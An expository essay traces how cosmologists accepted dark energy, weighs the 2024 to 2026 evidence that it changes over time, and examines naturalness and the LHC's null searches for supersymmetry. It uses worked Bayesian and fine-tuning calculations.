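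In the 1980s many theorists expected Ω to be exactly 1 and Λ to be zero. One reason was the theory of inflation, published by Alan Guth in 1981, which proposes that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. This expansion would have stretched space until it was almost perfectly flat. The theory also offered an explanation of how galaxies began, and it gained wide support long before anyone could measure the curvature well.

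Cosmologists also preferred Ω = 1 because it avoided a coincidence. In a universe of matter without Λ, the quantity (1/Ω) − 1 grows in proportion to the size of the universe, and it grows even faster in the early, radiation-filled stage. If Ω is 0.2 today, this quantity is 4. It was 0.004 when the microwave background formed and distances were 1,100 times smaller, and roughly 10⁻¹⁵ one second after the Big Bang. The density would have started extremely close to critical and departed from it only around the time people appeared to measure it. If Ω is exactly 1, it stays at 1 and no period is special. Bondi and Gold had also disliked the idea of a special time, but that dislike led them to a different model of the universe.

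A cosmological constant (Λ) leads to a similar coincidence. Matter thins out as the universe expands but Λ does not, so although Λ's energy density is somewhat greater than matter's today, it was about 600 million times smaller than matter's when the microwave background formed. Particle physicists also disliked the constant because their rough estimates of its size were absurdly large, and many assumed that some unknown principle made it exactly zero.

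The table compares the favoured universe with two alternatives, assuming an expansion rate of 70 km/s per megaparsec (3.26 million light-years). The last column gives the brightness of a supernova whose light the expansion has stretched by 50 percent, relative to its brightness in the critical universe.

| Universe | Matter, Ω | Share from Λ | Space | Age (billion years) | Supernova brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
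| Critical | 1 | 0 | Flat | 9.3 | 100% |
| Low density | 0.3 | 0 | Curved | 11.3 | 84% |
| Low density with Λ | 0.3 | 0.7 | Flat | 13.5 | 69% |

### The evidence against it

Galaxies near one another move under their mutual gravity, so their speeds indicate how much matter there is. In 1983 Marc Davis and Peebles used these speeds to estimate Ω at about 0.2. Defenders of the critical density replied that galaxies form only where matter is densest, so most of the matter could lie elsewhere. Peebles objected that the large empty regions between galaxies should then contain many small, faint galaxies, which surveys did not find.

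In 1993 Simon White and colleagues reached a similar density by a different method. The nuclear reactions of the Big Bang limit ordinary matter to about 5 percent of the critical density. In the Coma cluster of galaxies, ordinary matter is about 15 percent of the total mass. If the cluster is a fair sample of the universe, Ω is about 0.05/0.15, or one third.

A critical universe also seemed too young. Expanding at 70 km/s per megaparsec, it would be about 9 billion years old, but the oldest stars in the Milky Way seemed to be at least 12 billion. Allan Sandage and others measured a rate near 50, which gives 13 billion years and removes the conflict, so the argument depended on which rate was correct.

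Some cosmologists concluded that Λ was not zero. Ferreira and colleagues trace the argument from the ages of stars back to 1984. In 1990 George Efstathiou and colleagues showed that Λ would also explain the pattern in which galaxies cluster, and in 1995 Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt combined several lines of evidence. Each line of evidence could perhaps be accounted for without Λ, and cosmologists in the early 1990s were still seriously considering several models. Only a minority were interested in the idea of a missing energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that Joshua Frieman began planning a workshop on it in 1997, and that at first only a few dozen people signed up.

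### The supernovae of 1998

In early 1998 two teams reported that distant supernovae were fainter than they would be in any universe without Λ. They had observed type Ia supernovae, white dwarf explosions whose peak brightness is nearly the same once astronomers correct for how quickly they fade. The apparent brightness gives the distance, and the stretching of the light shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. Both teams had expected to measure how fast gravity was slowing the expansion, but they found that the expansion was speeding up.

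| | High-Z Supernova Search Team | Supernova Cosmology Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main paper | Riess and colleagues, 1998 | Perlmutter and colleagues, 1999 |
| Distant supernovae | 16 | 42 |
| Nearby supernovae for comparison | 34 | 18 |
| Evidence that Λ is positive | 3.0 or 4.0 sigma, depending on the method | 99% probability, or about 2.3 sigma |
| Result if space is flat | Λ positive at 7 or 9 sigma | Ω = 0.28, with an error of about 0.09 |

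The last two rows differ so much because the supernova data constrained one combination of matter and Λ better than either separately. A cosmologist who already trusted inflation, and therefore flat space, had much stronger evidence for Λ than one who did not. The nonempirical preference for flatness thus helped to overturn the nonempirical preference for a universe without Λ. A single 3 sigma result would hardly have been enough for someone who did not assume flatness, since the Bayes factor would have been about 90 even if Λ had been predicted exactly, which nobody had done.

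The results also depended on the auxiliary assumptions that dust between the galaxies had not dimmed the supernovae and that explosions long ago were not inherently fainter. Astronomers could test these assumptions with more distant supernovae. Matter was denser in the early universe, so if Λ is real, gravity was slowing the expansion then, and the most distant supernovae should look brighter than steadily accumulating dust would allow. Observations with the Hubble Space Telescope showed this in 2001 and more clearly in 2004.

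Other methods gave the same answer. In 2000 the balloon-borne experiment BOOMERANG measured the size of the spots in the microwave background and found space to be flat within about 12 percent. In 2001 a survey of galaxies by the 2dF instrument in Australia gave an Ω of about 0.3, meaning that matter supplies about 30 percent of the critical density. If space is flat, something else must supply the other 70 percent, a conclusion that does not depend on supernovae. In 2003 the WMAP satellite confirmed the flatness to about 2 percent and gave an age of 13.7 billion years. In 2005 two galaxy surveys detected the imprint of sound waves from the early universe, at the scale this model predicted.

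By then most cosmologists had accepted *dark energy*, the general name for whatever makes the expansion speed up, usually in the form of Λ. This took years, longer than the days physicists had needed to give up parity but far less time than astronomers had needed to accept Kepler's ellipse. Cosmologists were probably persuaded mainly because independent methods agreed. Peebles uses an example from Peirce to explain why such agreement is persuasive. Astronomers can measure the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists can measure it in a laboratory or derive it from electricity and magnetism. These methods share so little that they would be unlikely to agree by accident. Similarly, dust might have misled the supernova teams, but it could not also have changed the size of the spots in the microwave background.

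Λ also resolved old conflicts. It made the calculated age of the universe greater than that of its oldest stars, and it made the flat space predicted by inflation compatible with the low matter density that Peebles and others had measured. Cosmologists didn't need a new theory of gravity, because Einstein's equations already had a place for the constant. They kept their preference for flat space, which was right, but gave up their preference for a zero constant. They also had to accept the coincidence they had tried to avoid, that matter and dark energy have similar densities today.

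The acceleration has survived later challenges. In 2025 a group at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that younger stars produce fainter supernovae and that the expansion is no longer speeding up. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined 2,884 probable type Ia supernovae. If space is flat and dark energy has a constant ratio of pressure to density, their data show at 20 sigma that the expansion was accelerating about 2.5 billion years ago. When they allowed for the ages of the stars using one published method, their measure of the acceleration changed by only 0.001, against an error of 0.021. By June 2026 there was relief among astronomers that the expansion was still accelerating (Lea, 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*).

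### Evidence that dark energy is changing

Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its density times c². For a cosmological constant w is always −1. To look for change, they usually assume that w follows a straight line,

**w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)**

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

The strongest evidence that dark energy changes over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which measures the positions of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light-years apart. DESI measures how large this length appears at different distances, which shows how the universe expanded. In DESI's first two data releases, in 2024 and 2025, distances to relatively nearby galaxies were slightly smaller than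 those predicted from the microwave background assuming constant dark energy.

The newest DESI analysis, from summer 2026, adds measurements from more than 820,000 spectra of distant bright objects, mostly quasars. Hydrogen absorbed some of their light on its way to Earth. This hydrogen should cluster the same way along the line of sight as across it, but the pattern looks squashed or stretched if astronomers assume the wrong expansion history. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, used this effect to measure a ratio of distances about 11 billion years ago with 1 percent precision. The table shows how strongly each combination of data favours changing dark energy and, for comparison, curved space with a constant Λ. The supernova data come from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that used a telescope in Chile.

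| Data | Changing dark energy | Curved space |
|---|---|---|
| DESI | 1.9 sigma | 1.5 sigma |
| DESI and supernovae | 2.1 sigma | 2.0 sigma |
| DESI and microwave background | 2.7 sigma | 2.0 sigma |
| All three | 3.2 sigma | 2.2 sigma |

With all three, w₀ is −0.82 ± 0.05 and w_a is −0.65 ± 0.20. The density of dark energy is then proportional to

**a^(−3(1 + w₀ + w_a)) × e^(−3w_a(1 − a))**

With these values, the density of dark energy rose slowly until about 4 billion years ago, when it was about 8 or 9 percent higher than now, and has been falling since. The claimed effect is small, so errors of a few percent in the distances matter a great deal.

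The new hydrogen measurement slightly weakened the case for changing dark energy. It agrees with a constant Λ and lies about 2 sigma from the best-fitting model of changing dark energy. It also lowered the preference for that model in the DESI and microwave background data from 3.2 to 2.7 sigma. It does not rule out change, because it measures the universe 11 billion years ago, when dark energy was a negligible part of it, and the disagreement with a constant comes from much more recent times.

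The preference for changing dark energy used to depend more on the choice of supernovae. The next table shows that preference when different teams combined data from DESI and the microwave background with three collections of supernovae. The later columns use somewhat different microwave data and statistical methods, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

| Supernovae | DESI 2024 | DESI 2025 | Supernovae reanalysed, 2026 | With hydrogen data, 2026 |
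|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Union3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The Dark Energy Survey figure fell by one sigma after its team recalibrated the brightness measurements and corrected two errors, an approximate formula for dimming by dust and a weight rounded to 0.3 instead of 0.333. The supernova evidence alone for changing dark energy moved by less than 0.2 sigma. The combined result is more sensitive because it depends on small mismatches between kinds of data.

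The three supernova collections now agree, so the result no longer depends on which one a physicist picks. But they share many supernovae, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of separate methods around 2000. Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's sample and kept the results hidden from themselves until their method had passed a set of tests. They made a few corrections after seeing the results, but these changed little. They found 3.3 sigma, or 3.1 with a different statistical measure.

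Other analyses range from mild support to none:

- *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) combines four of the survey's own methods and finds a 2.8 sigma disagreement with the microwave background if dark energy is constant.
- *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (2026) reports that adding curvature, or a single constant w, is not enough to reconcile the survey's data with other measurements.
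- *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses data from the South Pole Telescope, finds less than 3 sigma for change with two of the three supernova collections.
- *Harnessing stellar kinematics to constrain dark energy with the double-source-plane gravitational lens* (2026) replaces the supernovae with a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of two others behind it. With DESI, this lens gives a disagreement with a constant of about 1 sigma or less, but it is a single object and may not be typical.
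- Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, conclude that the signal comes mainly from measurements of distance, rather than from how quickly matter has clumped together.

An error in the microwave data could also make constant dark energy appear to change. Electrons set free by the first stars scattered some of the microwave background, and if they scattered more of it than cosmologists think, DESI's measurements would agree with constant dark energy. Adame and colleagues tested this by leaving out the large-scale polarization data that limit estimates of the scattering. This removed the conflict with constant dark energy, but the result contradicted both the omitted data and the amount of matter that supernovae indicate.

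Some astronomers already accept that something is wrong with the standard model. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. New data from the European space telescope Euclid will help, but the products needed for cosmology will not be available until June 2027, according to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026).

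### How much the assumptions matter

The same data can look like excellent evidence for a cosmological constant. When Camilleri and colleagues assume that w is constant but let it take any value, they get −1.002 ± 0.017 from all their data combined. In the changing model, w was below −1 in the past and is above it now, so its average is very close to −1. The researchers advise caution about this average, because under a constant w the supernovae and galaxies disagree strongly with the microwave background.

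The straight line for w is also an assumption. Nobody derived it from a theory of dark energy, and a line that fits the recent past may be wrong about earlier times, which the data constrain only weakly. This matters most for the claim that w used to be below −1. *The optimal redshift for dark energy II* (2026) finds evidence that w crossed −1 when it uses the straight-line form. But without the microwave background, the galaxy and supernova data are less than 3 sigma from a w that always stayed above −1. Adame and colleagues partly address this concern by citing earlier DESI work in which more flexible curves led to the same conclusions as the line.

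A Bayesian comparison adds the question of which values were plausible beforehand. Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak preference for changing dark energy by this method, despite their 3.3 sigma. A rough calculation shows why. With two extra parameters, 3.3 sigma means that the best-fitting values make the data about 1,000 times more probable than a constant does. But the analysis allowed w₀ to lie anywhere from −3 to −0.4 and w_a anywhere from −3 to 2, an area of 2.6 × 5 = 13. The data narrow this to an area of about 0.02, so the Occam factor is about 0.02/13, or 1/650, and

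**Bayes factor ≈ 1,000 × 1/650 ≈ 1.5**

Using 3.1 sigma instead gives about 0.8, slightly in favour of a constant. If the permitted area had been ten times smaller, the factors would have been about 15 and 8. Few physicists expected w₀ to be near −3, so a smaller area would be reasonable, but only if they could justify it without looking at the DESI results. For Einstein's prediction of Mercury's orbit, other planets limited how large the effect could be. Physicists have no comparable limit on how dark energy might change, so reasonable people can read the same 3 sigma as moderate evidence or as almost none.

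### Whether data can single out a theory

Suppose later measurements establish that dark energy changes. Physicists would then want to know what it is. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that cosmological data can tell them. Most proposals involve a field that fills space and slowly changes, with a kinetic energy K and a potential energy V, for which

**w = (K − V) / (K + V)**

Theorists can choose almost any curve for the potential V. Dark energy has been important only recently, and in that time the field has moved along a short stretch of the curve. Many different curves are nearly the same over a short stretch, and astronomers can measure only a few numbers, such as w₀ and w_a, from the expansion and the growth of structure. Better measurements would still leave a large family of theories that fit equally well. Inflation has the same problem, and a recent catalogue lists 283 versions of the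 theory.

Ferreira and colleagues contrast this with the 1960s, when data settled the dispute between the steady state and the Big Bang. Only two theories were competing then, and they disagreed about whether the universe had changed at all. The present question is much finer, so the contrast does not mean that cosmology has become less testable. Data can still eliminate whole families of theories. K cannot be negative, so the simple fields in the formula always have a w of at least −1 when V is positive. Firm evidence that w was once below −1 would rule them all out.

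To choose among the remaining theories, cosmologists would have to look for effects beyond the expansion history, such as a new force that changes how matter clumps together. If they found none, they could choose only on grounds like simplicity, which was a poor guide when they expected Λ to be zero.

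## Naturalness and the search for supersymmetry, 1979 to 2026

Many particle physicists expected the cosmological constant to be zero because a tiny nonzero value seemed to need an extraordinary coincidence. They had the same worry about the mass of the Higgs boson, which experimenters discovered in 2012. They concluded that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) should find other new particles that would explain the Higgs mass. By late 2026 it had found none.

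The principle behind this expectation is *naturalness*, which requires that a theory's parameters need no delicate, unexplained adjustment to match what physicists observe.

### Three meanings of naturalness

Physicists use the word "naturalness" for three ideas, which Profumo separates. One is about symmetry. In lectures in 1979, the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a parameter may be very small only if setting it to zero would give the theory more symmetry. The electron's mass meets this condition. A massless electron would move at the speed of light, so nobody could overtake it and see its handedness reversed. A theory of massless electrons can therefore treat left-handed and right-handed electrons separately, which is an additional symmetry. Because of this symmetry, quantum effects can change the electron's mass only in proportion to the mass it already has, so a small mass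 stays small. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, point out that 't Hooft offered his criterion as a conjecture, although he also called it a "dogma" to follow.

Another idea is that physics on large scales should not depend delicately on physics on much smaller ones. For example, we can predict how ocean waves travel without knowing about atoms. Williams (2015), in *Naturalness, the Autonomy of Scales, and the 125 GeV Higgs*, argues that this independence is what physicists have really cared about, and that the technical definitions of naturalness are attempts to express it.

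Physicists also use "naturalness" for a numerical measure of fine-tuning, based on how strongly a measurable quantity responds to small changes in a theory's parameters. The symmetry criterion has no such number or threshold.

### Why the Higgs mass seemed to need protection

In quantum theory, short-lived fluctuations fill empty space and contribute to the masses of particles. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, gives the main contribution to the square of the Higgs mass as

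**δm_H² = [3G_F / (4√2 π²)] × (4m_t² − 2m_W² − m_Z² − m_H²) × E²**

Here G_F measures the strength of the weak force, and the masses are those of the top quark, the Higgs, and the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force. E is the highest energy at which the Standard Model holds. Physicists state masses as energies, in GeV or TeV (1,000 GeV). A proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV.

With the measured masses, the contribution is about 0.05 × E². It equals the observed value, (125 GeV)², when E is about 550 GeV. It is about 330 times too large at 10 TeV and about 5 × 10³² times too large at the Planck energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV, where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become important. Other contributions could cancel the excess, but they would have to match it to about one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre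 wide.

A symmetry protects the electron's mass from this problem. The Higgs boson has no spin, and the Standard Model contains no symmetry that protects the mass of a spinless particle.

*Supersymmetry* gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by one half. Quarks have partners called squarks, gluons (which carry the strong force) have gluinos, and the Higgs has higgsinos. A particle and its partner contribute to the Higgs mass with opposite signs, so their largest effects cancel. If the symmetry were exact, each partner would have the same mass as its known particle, and experimenters would have found the partners long ago. The partners must therefore be heavier, which makes the cancellation incomplete and leaves a remainder that grows with their masses. To keep the remainder small without relying on coincidence, the partners that affect the Higgs mass most should weigh no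 more than about 1 TeV.

Theorists had developed supersymmetry for other reasons, including the hope of unifying gravity with the other forces. Edward Witten explained in 1981 how it could protect the Higgs mass, and Savas Dimopoulos and Howard Georgi soon built a realistic model. The theory also seemed to explain dark matter, since the lightest partner particle, if stable, could survive from the early universe in roughly the right amount. Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, still calls the theory's structure "inherently elegant".

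Accounts differ on who first saw the Higgs problem. Giudice credits a paper that Kenneth Wilson wrote in 1970, while *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) argues that the paper contains neither a principle nor a problem of naturalness. In 2004 Wilson said it had been a "blunder" to claim that elementary spinless particles were unlikely at accessible energies.

### Putting a number on fine-tuning

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice introduced the most widely used measure of fine-tuning. It asks how strongly the square of the Z particle's mass, M_Z², responds to each basic parameter a of the theory, and takes the largest answer:

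**Δ = max | (a / M_Z²) × (∂M_Z² / ∂a) |**

If Δ is 10, raising the most sensitive parameter by 1 percent changes M_Z² by about 10 percent. Physicists describe Δ = 10 as a tuning of 10 percent and Δ = 100 as a tuning of 1 percent.

In the simplest supersymmetric models, M_Z² is approximately

**M_Z² = C − 2μ²**

where μ largely sets the mass of the higgsinos and C contains the effects of other partners. Suppose μ is 1 TeV. The measured M_Z is 91.19 GeV, so M_Z² is about 8,300 GeV², while 2μ² is 2,000,000 GeV². C must therefore be about 2,008,300 GeV², and two large numbers have to cancel almost completely. Taking μ² as the basic parameter gives

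**Δ = 2μ² / M_Z² ≈ 240**

but taking μ itself gives

**Δ = 4μ² / M_Z² ≈ 480**

because a 1 percent change in μ is a 2 percent change in μ². The two descriptions refer to the same model and the same cancellation. In both, raising μ by a tenth of a percent would cut M_Z² almost in half.

Δ also does not measure how probable a theory is. Profumo's example is the axion, a hypothetical particle that might make up dark matter. In one version, its abundance depends roughly on the square of an initial angle, so Δ is about 2, which looks natural. But if the axion belongs to physics at very high energies, the angle has to be about 0.003 radians. The chance of an angle that small would be only about 1 in 1,000 if all angles were equally likely.

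Physicists also had to decide how much tuning was too much. In the 1990s some insisted on a Δ below 10, which in the example keeps μ below about 200 GeV, or 140 GeV if μ is the basic parameter. They therefore predicted that LEP2, the last stage of the collider that preceded the LHC at CERN, would discover supersymmetry. LEP2 didn't find it, and by 2008 the surviving models needed a tuning of a few percent. Giudice remarked that the Sun and Moon look the same size from Earth to within about 5 percent by coincidence.

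### The principle's earlier record

The best success that physicists claim for naturalness is the prediction of the charm quark's mass. Two forms of the neutral kaon, a particle that contains a strange quark, differ in mass by about 7 parts in 10¹⁵. A calculation with only the lighter quarks gives a difference that grows as the square of the energy up to which the calculation is assumed to hold. This difference exceeds the measured value unless something new appears below about 2 GeV. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this argument to estimate the charm quark's mass before experimenters discovered the quark in 1974. Its mass is about 1.2 GeV.

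A similar argument about the masses of charged and neutral pions implies new physics below 850 MeV, and the rho meson appears at 770 MeV. The electron's electrical energy would also have been far too large without its antiparticle, the positron. But Giudice says that physicists constructed these two arguments after the discoveries. Bain (2019), in *Why be Natural?*, calls the empirical success of natural theories modest and doesn't find it a compelling reason to adopt the principle. That seems fair for a record with one clear prediction in advance. That prediction also used a specific calculation about kaons, so it supports the independence of scales more than it supports any general threshold for Δ.

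### What physicists expected and what the collider found

Before the LHC started, Giudice used the Higgs formula and the mass limits of the time to estimate that new physics should appear below about 1 TeV. Supersymmetry was the favourite candidate, but other proposals, such as extra dimensions of space or a Higgs made of smaller particles, pointed to similar energies. But in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, Giudice (2017) recalls a breakfast in 2003 at which someone asked what the LHC would find, and the Italian theorist Guido Altarelli answered that it would find nothing but the Higgs.

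At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, physicists bet on whether the LHC would find supersymmetry before 2010. The LHC started late, so in 2011 the side that had bet against a discovery agreed to extend the deadline to June 2016 and let everyone change sides. Few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that 20 physicists had signed "yes" in 2011 and that each owed a bottle of good cognac to the 24 winners. The signatories were not a random sample, but the split shows that confidence in supersymmetry was far from universal among theorists.

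't Hooft, who had written the symmetry criterion, was among those who bet against supersymmetry. Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* quotes his objection that supersymmetry "itself would also require an explanation". Nima Arkani-Hamed, who was among the losers, pointed out in Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* that the LHC had collected only 1 percent of its planned data. He said he favoured a version of the theory in which only half of the known particles have partners light enough to find. David Gross, who had lost a separate bet, said he would keep believing in supersymmetry but advised young physicists to look for something different.

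The collider's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have since searched much further. In most versions of the theory, the partners decay into ordinary particles and the lightest partner, which escapes undetected. Experimenters therefore look for collisions in which some momentum seems to be missing. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reviews the ATLAS searches, and Sekmen reviews those by CMS. The table adds results from *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025), *Search for long-lived charginos and τ-sleptons* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) and *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, 2026). Charginos are charged mixtures of higgsinos and the partners of the W, and sleptons are the partners of electrons and similar particles.

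| Partner | Masses ruled out up to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2.25 TeV (ATLAS), 2.46 TeV (CMS, one model) | ATLAS Collaboration; Sekmen |
| Squarks of the lighter kinds | 1.7 TeV | ATLAS Collaboration |
| Top squark, lightest partner massless | 1.23 TeV | Greco |
| Top squark, lightest partner only slightly lighter | 0.50 to 0.54 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
| Chargino | 1.12 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
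| Slepton, lightest partner massless | 0.70 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
| Chargino that is purely a higgsino | 0.225 TeV | ATLAS Collaboration |

These limits come from simplified models, in which only a few partners are light and they usually decay in one way. A full theory can have many kinds of decay, each harder to spot, so lighter partners may have gone undetected. Experimenters have closed some of the gaps. For example, less momentum goes missing if the lightest partner decays, but *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) still rules out gluinos below 1.8 TeV in one such model, however quickly the decay happens. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (2026), which uses some newer data, found slightly more events than expected, but the excess is compatible with chance.

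The weakest limit in the table is the one most directly connected to the fine-tuning example. If μ is 225 GeV, Δ is only about 12, or 24 if μ is the basic parameter. The case against natural supersymmetry therefore depends more on top squarks and gluinos. Top squarks affect C through quantum corrections, and gluinos affect it indirectly by changing the top squarks' masses. By 2017 Giudice judged that the limits on these particles meant that the simplest models required tuning of around a percent or worse.

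### What a null result can show

The LHC's failure to find superpartners makes supersymmetry less probable but cannot refute it, because theorists can propose models with heavier partners. *Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026) studies models whose gluinos weigh 4 to 8 TeV, and others whose gluinos even a collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC might not find.

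Suppose that before the LHC started a physicist gave a probability of 40 percent to supersymmetry with partners in reach, 20 percent to supersymmetry with partners out of reach, and 40 percent to no supersymmetry. Suppose also that the LHC had a 10 percent chance of missing partners that were in reach. The null result multiplies the first probability by 0.1 and the others by 1, which gives 4, 20 and 40. Dividing by their sum, 64, gives the new probabilities:

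| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetry, partners in reach | 40% | 6% |
| Supersymmetry, partners out of reach | 20% | 31% |
| No supersymmetry | 40% | 63% |

The probability of supersymmetry falls from 60 to about 38 percent, and most of the remainder belongs to versions that explain the Higgs mass less well. For someone who had relied more heavily on naturalness, with 55 and 5 percent as the first two figures, it would have fallen from 60 to about 21 percent. Physicists who raise the expected masses after each failed search without lowering their confidence in supersymmetry are in effect claiming that they had always given heavy partners a high probability. The same objection applies to choosing gravity's exponent to fit Mercury's orbit.

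The LHC results are stronger evidence against naturalness than against supersymmetry. Naturalness implied that new particles of some kind would appear near 1 TeV, and the LHC has found no sign of any of the proposed kinds. But a defender of naturalness can still accept a tuning of 1 percent, or hope for particles that are unusually hard to detect, so there is no definite point at which the principle fails.

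Finding supersymmetry now might not rescue naturalness either. LUX-ZEPLIN, an experiment that looks for dark matter with liquid xenon, has recorded a single unexpected event at a significance of 2.6 sigma, after allowing for the number of places where a fluctuation could have appeared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing LZ-Motivated TeV Higgsino Dark Matter through Heavier Sparticles at LHC*, interpret it as a higgsino of about 1.1 TeV. This is one of dozens of proposed explanations, and one event is weak evidence. If they are right, μ is about 1.1 TeV and Δ is about 290 or 580, so the higgsino's mass implies the kind of cancellation that supersymmetry was supposed to avoid.

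### Whether physicists should have trusted naturalness

In a 2017 essay, Giudice announced a "post-naturalness era" in which physicists had to reconsider a principle that had guided them for decades. He thought the Higgs problem remained, and compared it to an illness that persists when a doctor fails to diagnose it. He suggested that the explanation might lie in the history of the universe instead of an undiscovered symmetry. He also drew a comparison with the Michelson-Morley experiment, whose null result helped physicists change their ideas. Physicists had a better theory within two decades of that experiment, but nobody yet has a comparable replacement for naturalness.

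Giudice also called naturalness an "inescapable consequence" of the way physicists build effective field theories, which describe nature only up to some maximum energy. The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied in 2017, "Of course it is not", as *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) recounts.

Williams gives the most careful defence of Giudice's side. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved that, in a large class of theories, very heavy particles affect low-energy physics only by changing the values of the parameters that describe it. In theories without spinless particles these changes are small. Mathematics and experience therefore both gave physicists good reason to expect the Higgs mass to be insensitive to physics at much higher energies. Williams thinks that if it is sensitive after all, physicists have learned something important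 about nature, namely that its levels are less independent than they seemed.

This justifies the expectation but does not make it inescapable. Under the theorem, heavy particles can change a parameter, such as the Higgs mass, by any amount. Physicists can measure the Higgs mass and make accurate predictions without knowing why it has that value, as they do with other parameters. Williams later accepted that unnatural theories violate "the spirit, though not the letter" of the relationship between scales.

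According to Profumo's summary, Hossenfelder argues that naturalness amounts to an aesthetic preference that has rarely proved useful. To call the Higgs mass improbable, physicists need a probability distribution for the values it could have had. They have observed only one universe, so they have no data from which to derive one. If they choose a distribution themselves, they bring back the arbitrariness that naturalness was meant to remove. Hossenfelder admits that finely tuned theories still look ugly to her, but denies that this is evidence against them.

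The argument is convincing against anyone who reads Δ = 240 as odds of 240 to 1 against a theory. It is less convincing against the symmetry criterion or the independence of scales, since neither is stated as a probability. Gaillard and Lee also obtained a roughly correct mass for the charm quark by assuming there was no unexplained cancellation, so the assumption has been useful at least once.

Some theorists have tried to supply the missing distribution with a *multiverse*, a vast collection of universes with different parameters. The observed Higgs mass might then be typical of universes where observers can live. Williams (2018), in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, objects that this would answer a different question, because even if the value were probable, the Higgs mass would still depend delicately on physics at very high energies.

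Profumo agrees with Hossenfelder about probabilities but thinks that something objective remains. Δ changes with the choice of parameter, as it did for μ and μ². In an example about dark matter, Δ is 1.3 if the basic parameter is the small difference between two particles' masses and 48 if it is one of the masses. According to Profumo, the form of the relation between the parameter and the observed quantity stays the same under any acceptable change of parameter, meaning one that is smooth and reversible and stretches the logarithmic scale by a finite, nonzero amount. A quantity that varies as a power of one parameter, such as x², will also vary as a power of any other acceptable parameter, and one that varies exponentially, as e^(−x), will remain exponential.

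These conditions are too weak to preserve the form. For example, if a quantity is e^(−x) with x near 30, its Δ is about 30. Replacing x with y = e^x is a smooth, reversible change that stretches the logarithmic scale by a finite factor, also about 30. But the quantity is now 1/y, a simple power with a Δ of 1. Profumo could exclude y because it is not one of the theory's independent inputs, but describes that requirement as the weaker of the two, since the inputs may depend on an unknown deeper theory. The form therefore stays the same under simple changes such as μ to μ², but physicists need to know which parameters are fundamental to decide which other changes to allow.

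Profumo also argues that physicists had inherited an older faith in beauty, since they would not have spoken of a crisis if they had lost only a reasonable expectation. This may be true of some. But many had spent their careers on these theories, and the expectation had helped to justify a very expensive experimental programme. These facts could explain the disappointment equally well.

### The cosmological constant

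Naturalness has failed much more badly for the cosmological constant, which may represent the energy of empty space. The estimated contribution of quantum fluctuations to this energy grows as the fourth power of the highest energy at which the theory holds. If the theory holds up to 1 TeV, the estimate is roughly 10⁵⁸ times the observed value. If it holds up to the Planck energy, the factor is about 10¹²⁰ or more.

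New physics would have to appear at about 0.003 eV to avoid a cancellation. That energy corresponds to a distance of less than a tenth of a millimetre, and physicists have tested particle theories at distances many orders of magnitude smaller. Exact supersymmetry would make the energy of empty space zero if gravity is ignored, but the partners would then have to weigh almost the same as the known particles, which they do not.

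Defenders of naturalness can reply that this problem differs from the Higgs problem. The total energy of empty space has observable effects only through gravity, because without gravity only differences in energy matter. Gravity makes that energy curve space, but physicists have no reliable theory of gravity at the highest energies involved. Profumo therefore thinks that Williams's argument has its weakest support here, although physicists usually present the cosmological constant as the worst violation of naturalness. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means that the size of the number, 10¹²⁰, is little help in judging how much confidence the verdict deserves.

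In 1987 Steven Weinberg proposed a different kind of explanation for the small cosmological constant. If the constant varies between universes, observers can exist only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. Robert Dicke had earlier used similar reasoning to explain the huge numbers that led Dirac to propose that gravity weakens with time. Stars need billions of years to make carbon and the other elements of life, so any observer will find a universe whose age is huge compared with atomic timescales. Dicke's explanation requires only one universe with a long history, whereas Weinberg's requires many. Cosmologists have not agreed on how to calculate what is typical among them.

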